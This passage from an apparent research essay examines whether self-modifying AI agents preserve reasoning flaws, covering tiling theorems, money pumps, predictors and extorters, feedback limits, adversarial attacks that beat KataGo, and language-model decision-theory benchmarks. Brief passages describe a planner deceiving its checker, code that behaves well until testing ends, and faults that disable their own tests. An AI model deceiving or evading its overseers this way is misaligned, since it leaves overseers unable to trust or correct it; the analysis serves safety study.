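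The simplest theorem applies to an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy (its response to every possible observation) at once. It assumes that the agent's reward depends on its outward behaviour and not on how it thinks. Any policy that involves the agent rewriting itself is then worth the same as one that produces the same behaviour without a rewrite, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in advance and has no later decisions to trust. The method is also impractical, since 2 actions and 20 possible observations already give more than a million policies.

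Under a second version of the theory, an agent chooses each response separately and may fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from the same paper, an agent chooses a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks the other choice is green with probability q, then green is worth 10q and red is worth 5(1 − q), so it picks red whenever q is below one third. It would gain from being rewritten to always pick green.

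The theorem for this version therefore assumes that such problems do not arise and that each rewrite changes only one later response. The most demanding assumption is that the agent expects the action it will later choose to be worth at least as much as the best one available, even though it doesn't yet know which action that will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what it is. With a few further assumptions, they prove that the agent does not strictly prefer any rewrite, though they present the proofs as preliminary sketches.

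These results are about the agent's preferences, which come from its own probabilities, and those probabilities may be wrong. Under a theorem of this kind, an agent would keep any way of choosing that met the assumptions, even an unsound one. Updateless agents raise a particular form of this worry because they act on the beliefs they held before they learned anything. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the early beliefs of an agent with limited computing power could be almost arbitrary. They want such an agent to act as if it had learned from its evidence whenever that is advantageous, but they do not yet know how to guarantee this.

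Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, so moving to probabilities avoids one obstacle. Soares and Fallenstein nevertheless reported that many related difficulties carried over into early probabilistic logics. These findings are compatible, because Armstrong's point removes one proof that an agent can't trust a similar successor without showing that it can.

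Demski's January 2026 post *Understanding Trust: Project Update* describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, in which every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. The earlier theorems treated rewrites as a separate class of actions that always work. Demski calls the change incremental.

Another manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, tries to weaken the chess-move assumption. It argues that if the agent's expectation is off by some amount, its preference for a rewrite is off by at most that amount, and that the average error goes to zero as the agent learns. The work is much less established than the theorems it extends. Even if it is correct, the agent can still make occasional large errors while the average goes to zero. An agent that errs badly in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on makes only six bad errors in the first million rounds, but any of them could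 be a rewrite that it cannot undo.

### Changing scale and testing the result

Rewriting itself usually makes an agent more or less powerful, and a design that works at one level of ability may not work at another. Demski and Garrabrant call a design robust to scaling up if it keeps behaving well as it gets better at optimizing. The five-and-ten agent fails this requirement because a higher search limit makes it take the wrong bill. A design is robust to scaling down if it stays safe when it becomes weaker, even if it is no longer useful. FairBot passes because it defects when it has too little time to find a proof, so nobody can exploit it. But an AI system that is safe only if it learns human values very precisely could become dangerous when it learns them approximately.

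A design can also be robust to relative scale, which means that it does not depend on its parts being about equally capable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent with one part that forms beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to measure its own success. If the second part becomes much cleverer than the first, it may find that deceiving the first is the easiest way to succeed. An agent that modifies itself may create this imbalance by improving its parts one at a time, such as by upgrading its planner before its checker. Demski and Garrabrant want designers who rely on a certain scale to have strong reasons to think they are at that scale, though they don't treat a lack of robustness as fatal.

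An agent that can't prove a successor safe might test it instead. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the limits of testing with an imaginary program that should only ever print 1, where a single 0 would be a catastrophe. The tester can run the program but can't understand its code. A very short program can print 1 10^(10^100) times and then print 0. A tester who had checked a billion digits per second since the Big Bang would have seen about 4 × 10^26 digits, all of them 1.

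Suppose we knew the longest time that any program of a given length can run before it first prints a 0. We could then run a program of that length for that long and, if it hadn't printed a 0, trust that it never would. But no algorithm can calculate this time, or even an upper limit on it, for every length. Such an algorithm would settle whether any given program ever prints a 0, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem rules out. The longest time is a form of the Busy Beaver function, and it grows faster with program length than any function a computer can calculate, so a slightly longer program can run enormously longer before it prints a 0.

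Demski and Garrabrant show that the average wait also grows faster than any computable function, but a few extremely slow programs dominate that average, so it is a poor guide to a typical program. They also assume a tester who knows nothing about where the code came from. Developers are worse off when a search process produces a program they can't read, especially if the program has its own aims and a reason to behave well until testing ends.

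### Repair and its limits

Self-modification can let flaws survive, but it is also the most direct way for an agent to remove them. An agent with the right goal but a poor method has a reason to look for a better method, because it is doing worse by its own standards than it could. One commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* suggested studying this with a program that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly. A researcher would alter the code slightly, so that the program played worse but kept the same goal, and then let it modify itself. The commenter expected a sufficiently general program to try to turn itself back into the original, and proposed making larger alterations once the small ones were solved.

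Strong search should help here, since a search through many designs can find rare good ones as well as rare bad ones. A capable agent might also notice that the options it chooses keep turning out worse than it estimated, work out the optimizer's curse for itself, and correct its estimates. Later versions that inherit its mistakes would also inherit these corrections.

Whether the agent accepts a repair depends on how it judges the repaired version. Suppose the altered tic-tac-toe program has a faulty model of the game, in which opponents never play in one corner. If it compares itself with the original in real games, it will see that the original loses less often. If it simulates the games with its own model instead, the original will seem to waste moves defending a corner that nobody attacks, and the program may keep the fault.

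Soares and Fallenstein make a related distinction about which research people can leave to machines. A capable automated engineer could help improve computer vision even if its own vision were poor at first, and most agents would have an incentive to see better. They would be far more reluctant to ask an AI system for good ways to revise its confidence in claims before anyone had worked out probability theory, because nobody could state the task precisely. They also warn that an agent designed to be uncertain about human values and to learn them by observation could still resist changes to its learning framework, even if that framework were flawed.

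The five-and-ten agent is an extreme case. Suppose it can keep its program and get $5, or accept a rewrite and get $10. It accepts the rewrite by default, but keeps its program if it finds a proof that keeping it pays more. This is the original problem with the actions renamed, so with a long enough search the agent proves that the rewrite pays nothing and rejects it. An agent with the opposite default would accept the rewrite, but neither agent would have judged it soundly.

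Suppose each new generation of an agent's successors has a 1% chance of acquiring a certain fault and, if the previous generation had the fault, a 10% chance of removing it. In the long run, about 9% of generations have the fault. But if the fault also disables the test that would detect it, the chance of removal falls to zero, and the fault is present in 63% of lines of successors after 100 generations and in 99% after 500. Repair is therefore likely when a fault has visible costs, the agent can measure those costs in a way the fault doesn't affect, and the agent can undo a bad change. A flaw in the standard the agent uses to judge successors may meet none of these conditions, and it is then likely to last unless somebody outside the agent supplies a test that the flaw doesn't distort.

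## Whether errors of reasoning are selected for as errors of scoring are

Step 4 requires something that exposes errors of reasoning as reliably as a search for high scores exposes errors in the score. An agent might choose an action because it overestimates the action's value, never try an action because it underestimates the action's value, or meet other agents who profit from its mistakes.

### Overestimated actions

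Suppose an agent is choosing refrigerators for a vaccine store and wants only to keep the vaccines cold. An expensive refrigerator with its own battery fails in 2% of years, and a cheap one fails in 10%. To estimate the risk that several cheap ones all fail, the agent multiplies their failure rates. It gets 1% for two, 0.1% for three and 0.001% for five. This would be correct if the refrigerators failed independently. But the cheap ones fail only in power cuts, which stop them all at once, so the true risk is 10% however many there are.

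An agent that considers only single refrigerators buys the expensive one and has a 2% risk. An agent that also considers pairs buys two cheap ones and has a 10% risk. If it considers sets of five, the risk stays at 10%, but it underestimates that risk by a factor of 10,000 instead of 10.

Step 4 holds in this case. The agent has the right goal but forms its expectations wrongly, and a wider search exposes this fault because the fault makes some options look better than they are. This is the optimizer's curse with a systematic error in place of random noise. An error that affects all options alike does not have this effect. An agent that halved every estimate of risk would still rank the options in the same order and make the same choice.

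### Actions the agent never tries

Underestimates work differently. Suppose a delivery agent knows that its usual route earns 5 a day. It starts with a guess of what any other route earns, counts that guess as one day's experience, and averages it with what it actually earns on that route.

One alternative really earns 3, but the agent guesses 12. It takes this route for four days, until the average has fallen to 4.8, and then returns to the usual one, having earned 8 less than if it had never left. Another alternative really earns 10, but the agent guesses 2. A single day on that route would raise the average to 6 and correct the mistake, but the agent never takes it, because 2 is less than the 5 it earns on its usual route. Over a thousand days it earns 5,000 less than it could have.

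An agent tends to discover its overestimates by acting on them. It doesn't act on the options it underestimates, so those errors last. Search doesn't select for underestimates, and considering more routes doesn't make them worse and may even help, since the agent might find another good route.

Exploration is the usual cure. If the agent tried the underrated route on a random 1% of days, it would wait about 100 days for its first try and lose about 500. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that learn a value for each action from the rewards they receive. It proves that if such an agent settles on a way of acting, all the actions it still takes must be equally good. It proves nothing about the actions the agent has given up unless the agent never stops exploring, so an agent that stops could keep taking the same bad action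 forever.

The five-and-ten problem is an exception to the rule that search does not cause underestimates, because a longer search for proofs creates a spurious counterfactual that underestimates the value of an action.

### Traders who profit from a mistake

An outside adversary may also search for latent flaws in a decision procedure. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, proposes that even a superintelligent system could have stable flaws in how it makes decisions that rarely matter in normal use but cause obvious mistakes when someone exploits them. He presents this as a hypothesis and thinks some such flaws could help keep a dangerous system under control.

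The best-known way to exploit an agent is a money pump, a series of trades in which it loses money and gains nothing. Suppose an agent prefers an apartment in Rome to one in Madrid, one in Madrid to one in Paris, and one in Paris to one in Rome, and will pay $1 to swap its apartment for one it prefers. If it starts with the apartment in Paris, a trader can offer it the one in Madrid, then the one in Rome, then the one in Paris again, leaving it with its original apartment and $3 less.

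Many AI safety writers generalize from examples like this. They say that "coherence theorems" show that an agent must act as if it maximizes expected utility, a single consistent measure of value weighted by probability, or risk following a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect and better in none. Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no such theorem exists. Money-pump arguments do reach this kind of conclusion, but they rely on further assumptions about what the agent does when it sees the trades coming. The paper also distinguishes two claims that people base on such arguments. Philosophers usually conclude that rationality requires consistent preferences, while AI safety writers conclude that sufficiently advanced agents will have them.

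The most often cited theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if it maximizes expected utility. The theorem does not involve trades or losses. One of its conditions is that the agent can rank any two options, but an agent can break this condition without losing anything. Suppose an agent cannot rank a surgeon's job against a pilot's, even if the surgeon's pay rises by $1,000. It might trade the better-paid surgeon's job for the pilot's, then trade the pilot's for the surgeon's job at the original pay, and so lose $1,000. It can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than what it has already turned down.

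Some readers thought Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too strictly, since the term can also cover looser results that connect avoiding some kind of waste with having some kind of consistency. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) later stated such a result for a world in which actions have deterministic results and only the final state matters. This answers the claim that no coherence theorems exist, but the setting is far too simple to show what real agents will become.

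In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) had already argued, against Rohin Shah, that the arguments describe a pressure on agents but don't prove where they will end up. This weaker reading seems the most useful one here, and it counts against step 4. An agent that pays $3 to end up back where it started has a reason to change its preferences, and more thought should make the loss easier to notice. Anyone who accepts both the coherence arguments and step 4 has to explain which flaws are not subject to this pressure.

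Current language models give inconsistent answers. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models how much a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels, and what payment would make the person indifferent between two options. The payment should equal the difference between the two prices, but the discrepancies were large and persistent. Suppose a model values one flight at $300 and another at $260, but would pay $70 to exchange the $260 flight for the $300 one. An agent that acted on all three answers could pay the $70, sell the $300 flight at that price and buy back the $260 flight, leaving it with the flight it started with and $30 less.

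*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result. The models it studied were coherent about the economic content of their choices, but economically irrelevant features also swayed them. A trader who controlled how the options were presented might exploit that. Neither result shows that anyone has exploited a model this way. The 2026 paper also found that the main failures of this kind were not fixed properties of the base model, so further training may remove them.

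### Predictors and extorters

A causal reasoner can lose money even if its preferences are consistent. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives an example in which a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 into each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box the buyer takes therefore has a 25% chance of containing $3. It is worth 75 cents on average, so he loses an average of 25 cents.

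A causal reasoner buys anyway. It treats the contents as fixed and knows the seller filled at least one box, so it must give one of them at least a 50% chance of containing $3 and value that box at $1.50 or more. Once it has paid, it agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty. More computing time does not help, because it reasons the same way whatever it believes about the prediction.

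The seller can also guarantee that the causal reasoner loses money. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The causal reasoner foresees that it will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so it pays the 20 cents. It could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

These schemes work even if the seller predicts only slightly better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still expects at least $1.05 from one of them but gets about 95 cents on average. People are predictable enough for such schemes to work on them. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people and had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

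A buyer could defend himself by tossing a coin that the seller cannot predict. But a causal reasoner never strictly prefers to toss a coin, and a seller who can see the toss could empty both boxes in response. The buyer could also consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the worst of them. Each box is probably empty under one of them, so he buys neither. Such a repair can be narrow, however. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that this agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

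Their example matters for step 4 because of the seller's motive. An agent may never face Newcomb's problem, so a flaw that appears only there might do it no harm in practice. But if an agent will voluntarily hand over money in some situation, other people have a reason to create that situation.

Exploiters don't always need to predict the agent. In a case that Casper discusses, the bookmaker needs only statistics about smokers. A lesion is present in more than 75% of smokers and absent in more than 75% of non-smokers. Smoking is worth 1 to someone without the lesion and −1 to someone with it. A causal reasoner who thinks it has a 40% chance of having the lesion expects to gain 0.2 from smoking, so it smokes. Because it is now a smoker, it raises that chance to, say, 80%. It then accepts a bet that pays 0.5 if it has the lesion and loses 1.5 if it doesn't, because it expects to gain 0.1. Together,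 smoking and the bet lose 0.5 whether or not it has the lesion.

Evidential decision theory, the main rival of causal decision theory, recommends the action that would be the best news. It has its own weakness, called XOR blackmail. Suppose an honest and perfect predictor sends an agent a letter only if either the agent's house has termites or the agent will respond by paying $1,000, but not both. An evidential reasoner pays, because a recipient who pays has no termites, but paying doesn't keep termites away. If 1% of houses have termites, this agent gets the letter and pays in the other 99% of cases, losing $990 on average.

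Extorters who make ordinary threats also gain by searching for agents that will pay. Suppose an extorter can do 100 worth of damage and demands 50 to refrain. It threatens only agents it expects to pay, and its predictions are wrong 5% of the time. Over a hundred opportunities, an agent that always pays receives about 95 threats and loses about 4,750, while one that always refuses receives about five and loses about 500. Once a threat has arrived, though, paying loses 50 and refusing loses 100, so some decision theorists think the agent should then pay, and they would not count doing so as an error of reasoning.

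In all these cases, the damage depends on how hard other agents search, and the agent's own search may help it see a trap.

### Reality hits back at mistakes

Unlike a wrong goal, a false belief or a bad method of choosing makes an agent do worse by its own standards. The agent that bought pairs of cheap refrigerators will discover its mistake if it equips a hundred stores, because it expects one failure in the first year and sees about ten. If instead its designers forgot to include noise in its goal, and the refrigerators keep the neighbours awake, the agent notices no loss. Somebody else has to object, because better reasoning only helps the agent buy more of them.

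Yudkowsky makes this contrast himself in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to end in disaster. "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions," he writes. He says that a broken method of updating beliefs also produces failed predictions, and that training repairs it. But many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in the cases that training covers, so nothing comparable corrects a goal that goes wrong only in other cases. He concludes that an AI system's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its alignment will.

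Yudkowsky uses the contrast to argue that giving an AI system the right goals is hard. The contrast also counts heavily against step 4, because if training tends to repair errors of reasoning but not errors in goals, evidence about flawed scores is a poor guide to flawed reasoning. Soares, too, thinks a seriously flawed design would most likely just not work.

MIRI's list partly answers this, though. MIRI warns that a much more intelligent system has new options and perhaps new ways of thinking, so some problems may first appear at that level. Feedback given to a weaker system would not have corrected them. But the list's main example, a system deceiving its programmers, is a problem of goals.

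### Where feedback fails

Feedback corrects a mistake only if the agent receives it repeatedly and survives the early losses. A one-off choice does not provide repeated feedback. An agent that equips a single store with cheap refrigerators, for example, has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong in its first year. If a failure would destroy the agent or do irreversible harm, feedback from the first failure comes too late to prevent the damage.

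Even so, an agent can learn about rare choices from common ones. Multiplying the probabilities of related risks as if they were independent also causes mistakes with backup files and spare parts, where mistakes are minor and frequent. An agent that drops the habit there also drops it for one-off choices. The errors that go uncorrected are those that appear only in unusual choices, such as a mistaken test for whether to trust a successor.

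Repeated feedback can also fail if the truth is not among the possibilities that the agent considers. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that embedded agents are normally in this position and can become confidently wrong. For example, an agent might think a coin must come up heads either 40% or 60% of the time, when the coin is in fact fair. Suppose 10,000 tosses produce 50 more heads than tails, an unremarkable result in which 50.25% of tosses are heads. Each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, so an agent starting from even odds ends up favouring 60% by more than 600 million to one.

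A predictor that responds to an agent's policy, including how often the agent takes each action, is the most troublesome case for the idea that feedback corrects reasoning. Bell and colleagues turned Newcomb's problem into a repeated game. The agent takes only the closed box with probability p, and the predictor, who knows p, fills that box with the same probability. The closed box is worth 10 when full, and the open box is worth 5. Taking only the closed box therefore earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5.

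Whatever p is, taking both boxes earns 5 more, so an agent that learns from its rewards shifts towards taking both. But its average reward is 5 + 5p. For an agent that starts at p = 0.5, this falls from 7.5 to 5 by the time it has finished learning. Always taking only the closed box would have earned it 10. Bell and colleagues prove that learners of this type can settle only on a policy whose actions are all the best available given that policy, which rules out always taking only the closed box.

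This is a better example for step 4 than the money pumps. The reward is correct, the agent tries both actions many times, and nobody is trying to exploit it, yet more learning makes its results worse. The fault is in the learning method, which attributes each reward to the action and leaves out the effect of the agent's policy on what the predictor does.

The answer still depends on how the predictor works. Bell and colleagues note that ordinary learning methods apply if the predictor foresees each action with a fixed accuracy instead of responding to p. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski says the outcome depends on whether the predictor knows the agent's next action better than the agent does. If so, an evidential reasoner learns to take one box. Otherwise it learns to take both, because the prediction adds nothing to what it could already infer about the box from knowing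 its own choice.

Other decision methods can do better. Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent, which judges its options by their worst case when it has no good grounds for assigning probabilities. It made the best choice in Newcomb's problem, but so far they have tried the method only on simple problems in which the agent's situation does not change from one choice to the next.

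Feedback from an overseer can also reinforce errors of reasoning. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that try to maximize a score that an overseer gives them based on how valuable the overseer expects their actions to be. Both the agent's decision theory and the overseer's can then affect what the agent does. For example, an overseer who mistakenly always treats the contents of Newcomb's boxes as fixed would give taking both boxes the higher score.

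### How many decisions are like this

Bell and colleagues believe that such situations are common wherever AI systems deal with people or with each other. Their main example is a self-driving car that always drives cautiously. On any given day caution may be the better choice, and a trial that picked a driving style at random each morning would show this. But once other drivers know that these cars always give way, they cut in front of them more often, as has reportedly happened to timid cars. People also watch fewer cat videos than they would like if they know a recommendation system will respond by offering more.

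Bell and colleagues add that most real situations are only partly like this, since most of what happens around a car depends on what it does, not its reputation. Suppose one action always earns g more than another, whatever people expect, but a reputation for taking the other is worth b. A learner that looks only at actions always takes the first, which is a mistake only if b is greater than g. It is a mistake in the repeated Newcomb game, where g is 5 and b is 10. In most everyday decisions, reputation is probably worth less than the direct gain, so the learner chooses correctly without understanding why.

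AI systems may face more of the exceptions than people do. Someone with a copy of a program can test its responses many times before making it an offer, which isn't possible with a human buyer. Irreversible choices are rare, but they include some of the most important, such as whether an agent should rewrite itself. Nobody seems to have counted how many decisions fall into these groups. It is reasonable to expect feedback to correct most errors in ordinary, repeated work, but not in choices that are irreversible or that other agents can anticipate.

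| Kind of flaw | What searches for it | Does feedback correct it? | Does more search make it worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score overrates some options | The agent's own search | Only if people notice and change the score | Often, depending on how large the errors get |
| Reasoning overrates some actions | The agent's own search | Usually, if the choice is repeated and the agent survives it | Yes, until the agent corrects it |
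| Reasoning underrates some actions | Nothing | Only if the agent explores or learns from others | Usually not, though a longer search for proofs can create the error |
| Others can profit from the agent's choices | Traders, predictors and extorters | Sometimes, if the agent can see what it is losing | Their search does; the agent's own may help it |
| The agent ignores how others respond to its policy | Nothing | Not if it learns only the value of each action | More learning can, even with a correct reward |

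## What searches have found in working systems

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a real system, unlike the refrigerator buyer and the causal reasoner in the thought experiments. It has the right goal but a hidden error in its judgement, which researchers found by searching for it.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a group of stones by surrounding it, leaving no empty point beside it. The program KataGo learned to win by playing against itself, and winning is also what its designers wanted. To choose a move, it uses a neural network that suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. It then explores possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, which are roughly the positions the program examines before each move.

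If KataGo's network evaluates a position incorrectly, the program mispredicts where its moves will lead, which is a fault in its decision procedure rather than its goal.

### An opponent trained to find mistakes

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It trained only on its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training began against an early version of KataGo that did no search. Whenever the adversary was winning often enough, it moved on to a stronger version or to one that searched more.

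The first adversary needed 0.13% of the computing used for KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and the adversary was ahead at that point under the computer Go scoring rules that KataGo had learned. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

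Repeating the training against the repaired program produced a completely different attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

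The table shows how it did against KataGo without the passing rule. The adversary itself used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games the adversary won | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Only 50 games were played at each of the two highest levels, so the difference between 82% and 72% may be chance, but the fall from 97.3% is too large to be chance. More search protects KataGo, but the benefit grows very slowly. At 4,096 visits, KataGo plays much better than the best human players. With about 2,400 times as much search, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still loses most of its games to this opponent.

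Part of the reason may be that the number of possible continuations grows quickly with each move. If KataGo considered five moves at every turn, 4,096 visits would cover sequences about five moves long, and ten million would cover sequences about ten moves long. Its real search is more selective and follows promising lines further. But if the network misjudges every position leading up to the capture, the search has to reach the capture to reveal the mistake.

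The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. It doesn't depend on looking far ahead either, since more than 600 visits per move didn't help and may have made it worse. It found the weakness during training, where only beating this particular opponent counted. This fits the earlier point that a search finds a flaw if its criterion is related to where the flaw lies.

### A weakness that years of play had missed

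KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals have used it to practise and to analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before they did.

People could learn the ring attack once the adversary had found it. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would be almost certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against several other leading Go programs. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, also won 6.1% of its games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

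KataGo had plenty of feedback, since it played itself repeatedly and could learn from every loss. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suspect that self-play was itself the problem. A program may explore too little when its opponent is equally strong and evaluates positions the same way. If both sides wrongly judge a ring to be safe, neither will attack it, so neither will learn that the attack works. The delivery agent that never tried the better route had the same problem.

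As KataGo improved, it became vulnerable to different attacks rather than simply more vulnerable. An attack that beat the final version also beat one from about a quarter of the way through training, but did poorly against a still earlier one. Attacks that worked on that early version did poorly against the later ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that versions from different stages of training may have their own weaknesses.

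### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. This defeated the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network using only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000 visits, although they played only 40 games at the higher setting.

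Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. They trained new adversaries against KataGo networks that had received more than twice as much of the special training. One adversary exploited an unrelated weakness by getting KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits that Tseng and colleagues set as the threshold for superhuman play. In February 2024, the developer added examples of this attack and a new ring attack to KataGo's training. Another ring attack then won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

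In another defence, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat every adversary it had trained against, but the last adversary, trained against that final version, still won 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536 search visits per move.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary that had not played against the versions of KataGo from the earlier rounds. With less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program, it won 81% of games when that program searched with 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, so an eightfold increase in search stopped this attack almost completely.

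KataGo's type of network processes the board by combining local patterns, and KataGo's developer had suggested that it might therefore learn a rule for judging small groups that fails on large ones. For the last defence, Tseng and colleagues tested this theory by training a strong Go program with a different design, a vision transformer. At 65,536 visits, the program lost 78% of its games to an adversary adapted to it, so the original design is probably not the cause of the weakness.

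All three defences made attacks harder, but none prevented them. The ring attacks differ in details such as the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it, but human players find these differences subtle and can defend against each version about equally easily. KataGo learned to handle the versions it had seen, but it did not learn whatever lets a person recognize a new one. In Yudkowsky's terms, its trainers blocked attacks one at a time and left the false assumption in place.

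Tseng and colleagues still think that training against enough different attacks might produce a fully robust program. In their arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, so faster ways of finding attacks would also help the defence.

### Whose search exposed the error

KataGo is good evidence that an agent can have the right goal, play far better than any human and still have a serious error in its expectations that ordinary use doesn't reveal. It also shows that a strong search can find such an error, and to that extent it supports step 4 with a real system.

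But an opponent built only to make KataGo lose ran the search that found the error. When KataGo itself searched more, the adversaries won less often. The five-step argument, however, requires an agent's own search to lead it into its mistakes.

KataGo's search does contribute in one way, by looking for moves with a high estimated chance of winning. Because the network overrates positions with vulnerable rings, KataGo plays into them. The refrigerator buyer also overrated some of its options, and a wider search made its choices worse.

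The two cases probably differ because KataGo can look further ahead. The rules of Go determine exactly what each move does to the board, so a search that goes far enough replaces the network's estimate with the actual result. When the refrigerator buyer considers larger sets, it applies the same faulty formula to more options and never finds out what happens in a power cut. More search is therefore more likely to correct a false expectation, and less likely to exploit it, when the agent can reliably work out the consequences instead of only making more estimates of the same kind. Few practical decisions have rules as complete as those of Go.

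It is unclear how far the Go results apply to other systems. Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But Tseng and colleagues argue that a robust system should be easier to build for Go than for most other tasks, because an attacker can only make legal moves and the program trains against an opponent from the start. If that is right, systems with more varied inputs will be harder to protect.

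### Language models and problems about themselves

KataGo, like a chess program, never has to reason about itself, but a language model may have to, for example if it works with copies of itself or negotiates with someone who has already tested a copy of it.

DTBench, a 2024 set of multiple-choice questions, tests how well language models understand such situations. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions. According to Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, the current version has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 that ask for a model's own view, such as whether to take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. Random guessing would get 40% of the 407 right.

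The best models now make almost no mistakes on multiple-choice questions about decision theory. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 answered 98% correctly, missing about eight. If such a model chooses badly in a Newcomb-like problem, ignorance of decision theory is unlikely to be the reason. But a multiple-choice test cannot show how the model would act if it met such a problem while working.

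Models do less well at giving consistent answers. Cooper and colleagues test this with a second dataset, ACCoRD, which covers questions people must settle mostly by argument because there is little evidence to check an answer against. They might ask one copy of a model how likely A is, and another copy how likely A and B are to both be true. The second answer should never be higher than the first.

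Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to A and a 35% probability to A and B both being true, and will bet at those odds. A trader can pay the model 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true, and sell it a ticket for 35 cents that pays $1 if both are true. The trader is 5 cents ahead and can't lose, because whenever he has to pay out $1 he also collects $1. The index uses 567 such tests that Cooper and colleagues checked themselves. In August 2026, the best models were still well below a perfect score.

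These two datasets each make up 20% of the index. The other 60% measures how closely a model's ratings of philosophical and strategic arguments match those of experts. The experts don't fully agree, so Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91. Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 73.6. Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. More capable models are generally better at this kind of reasoning, but Fable 5, which was Anthropic's best model on many other tests, did not come first.

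It is harder to tell whether longer thinking helps, because Cooper and colleagues ran every model at its highest effort setting. For a fair comparison, researchers would give the same model the same questions at several effort settings and record both its errors and its contradictions.

More capable models tend to favor evidential over causal decision theory more often on the 130 questions about their views. These questions have no agreed answers, so the trend doesn't show that more capable models reason better. The cause is unclear. The models may have reasoned through the problems, or they may have been trained on more text by people who favor evidential decision theory.

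A model's stated view on one problem may also not carry over to a closely related one. In the blog post *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, jacktlab reports pilot results in which models were less willing to cooperate with a copy of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma than to take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. The two problems have the same structure, since in both the agent gives up a sure gain because its choice is evidence of what another party has done or will do. A model that treats them differently may be repeating a familiar answer to a famous puzzle. jacktlab presents the results as preliminary and leaves open how much the wording of the problem matters.

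### How training could teach the worse choice

Casper argues that how an agent learns determines which decision theory its behaviour resembles. If it learns only from the money it receives in Newcomb's problem, it finds that taking one box pays better. If it also compares its winnings with what the other choice would have earned from the same boxes, taking both always looks better, and it learns to behave like a causal reasoner.

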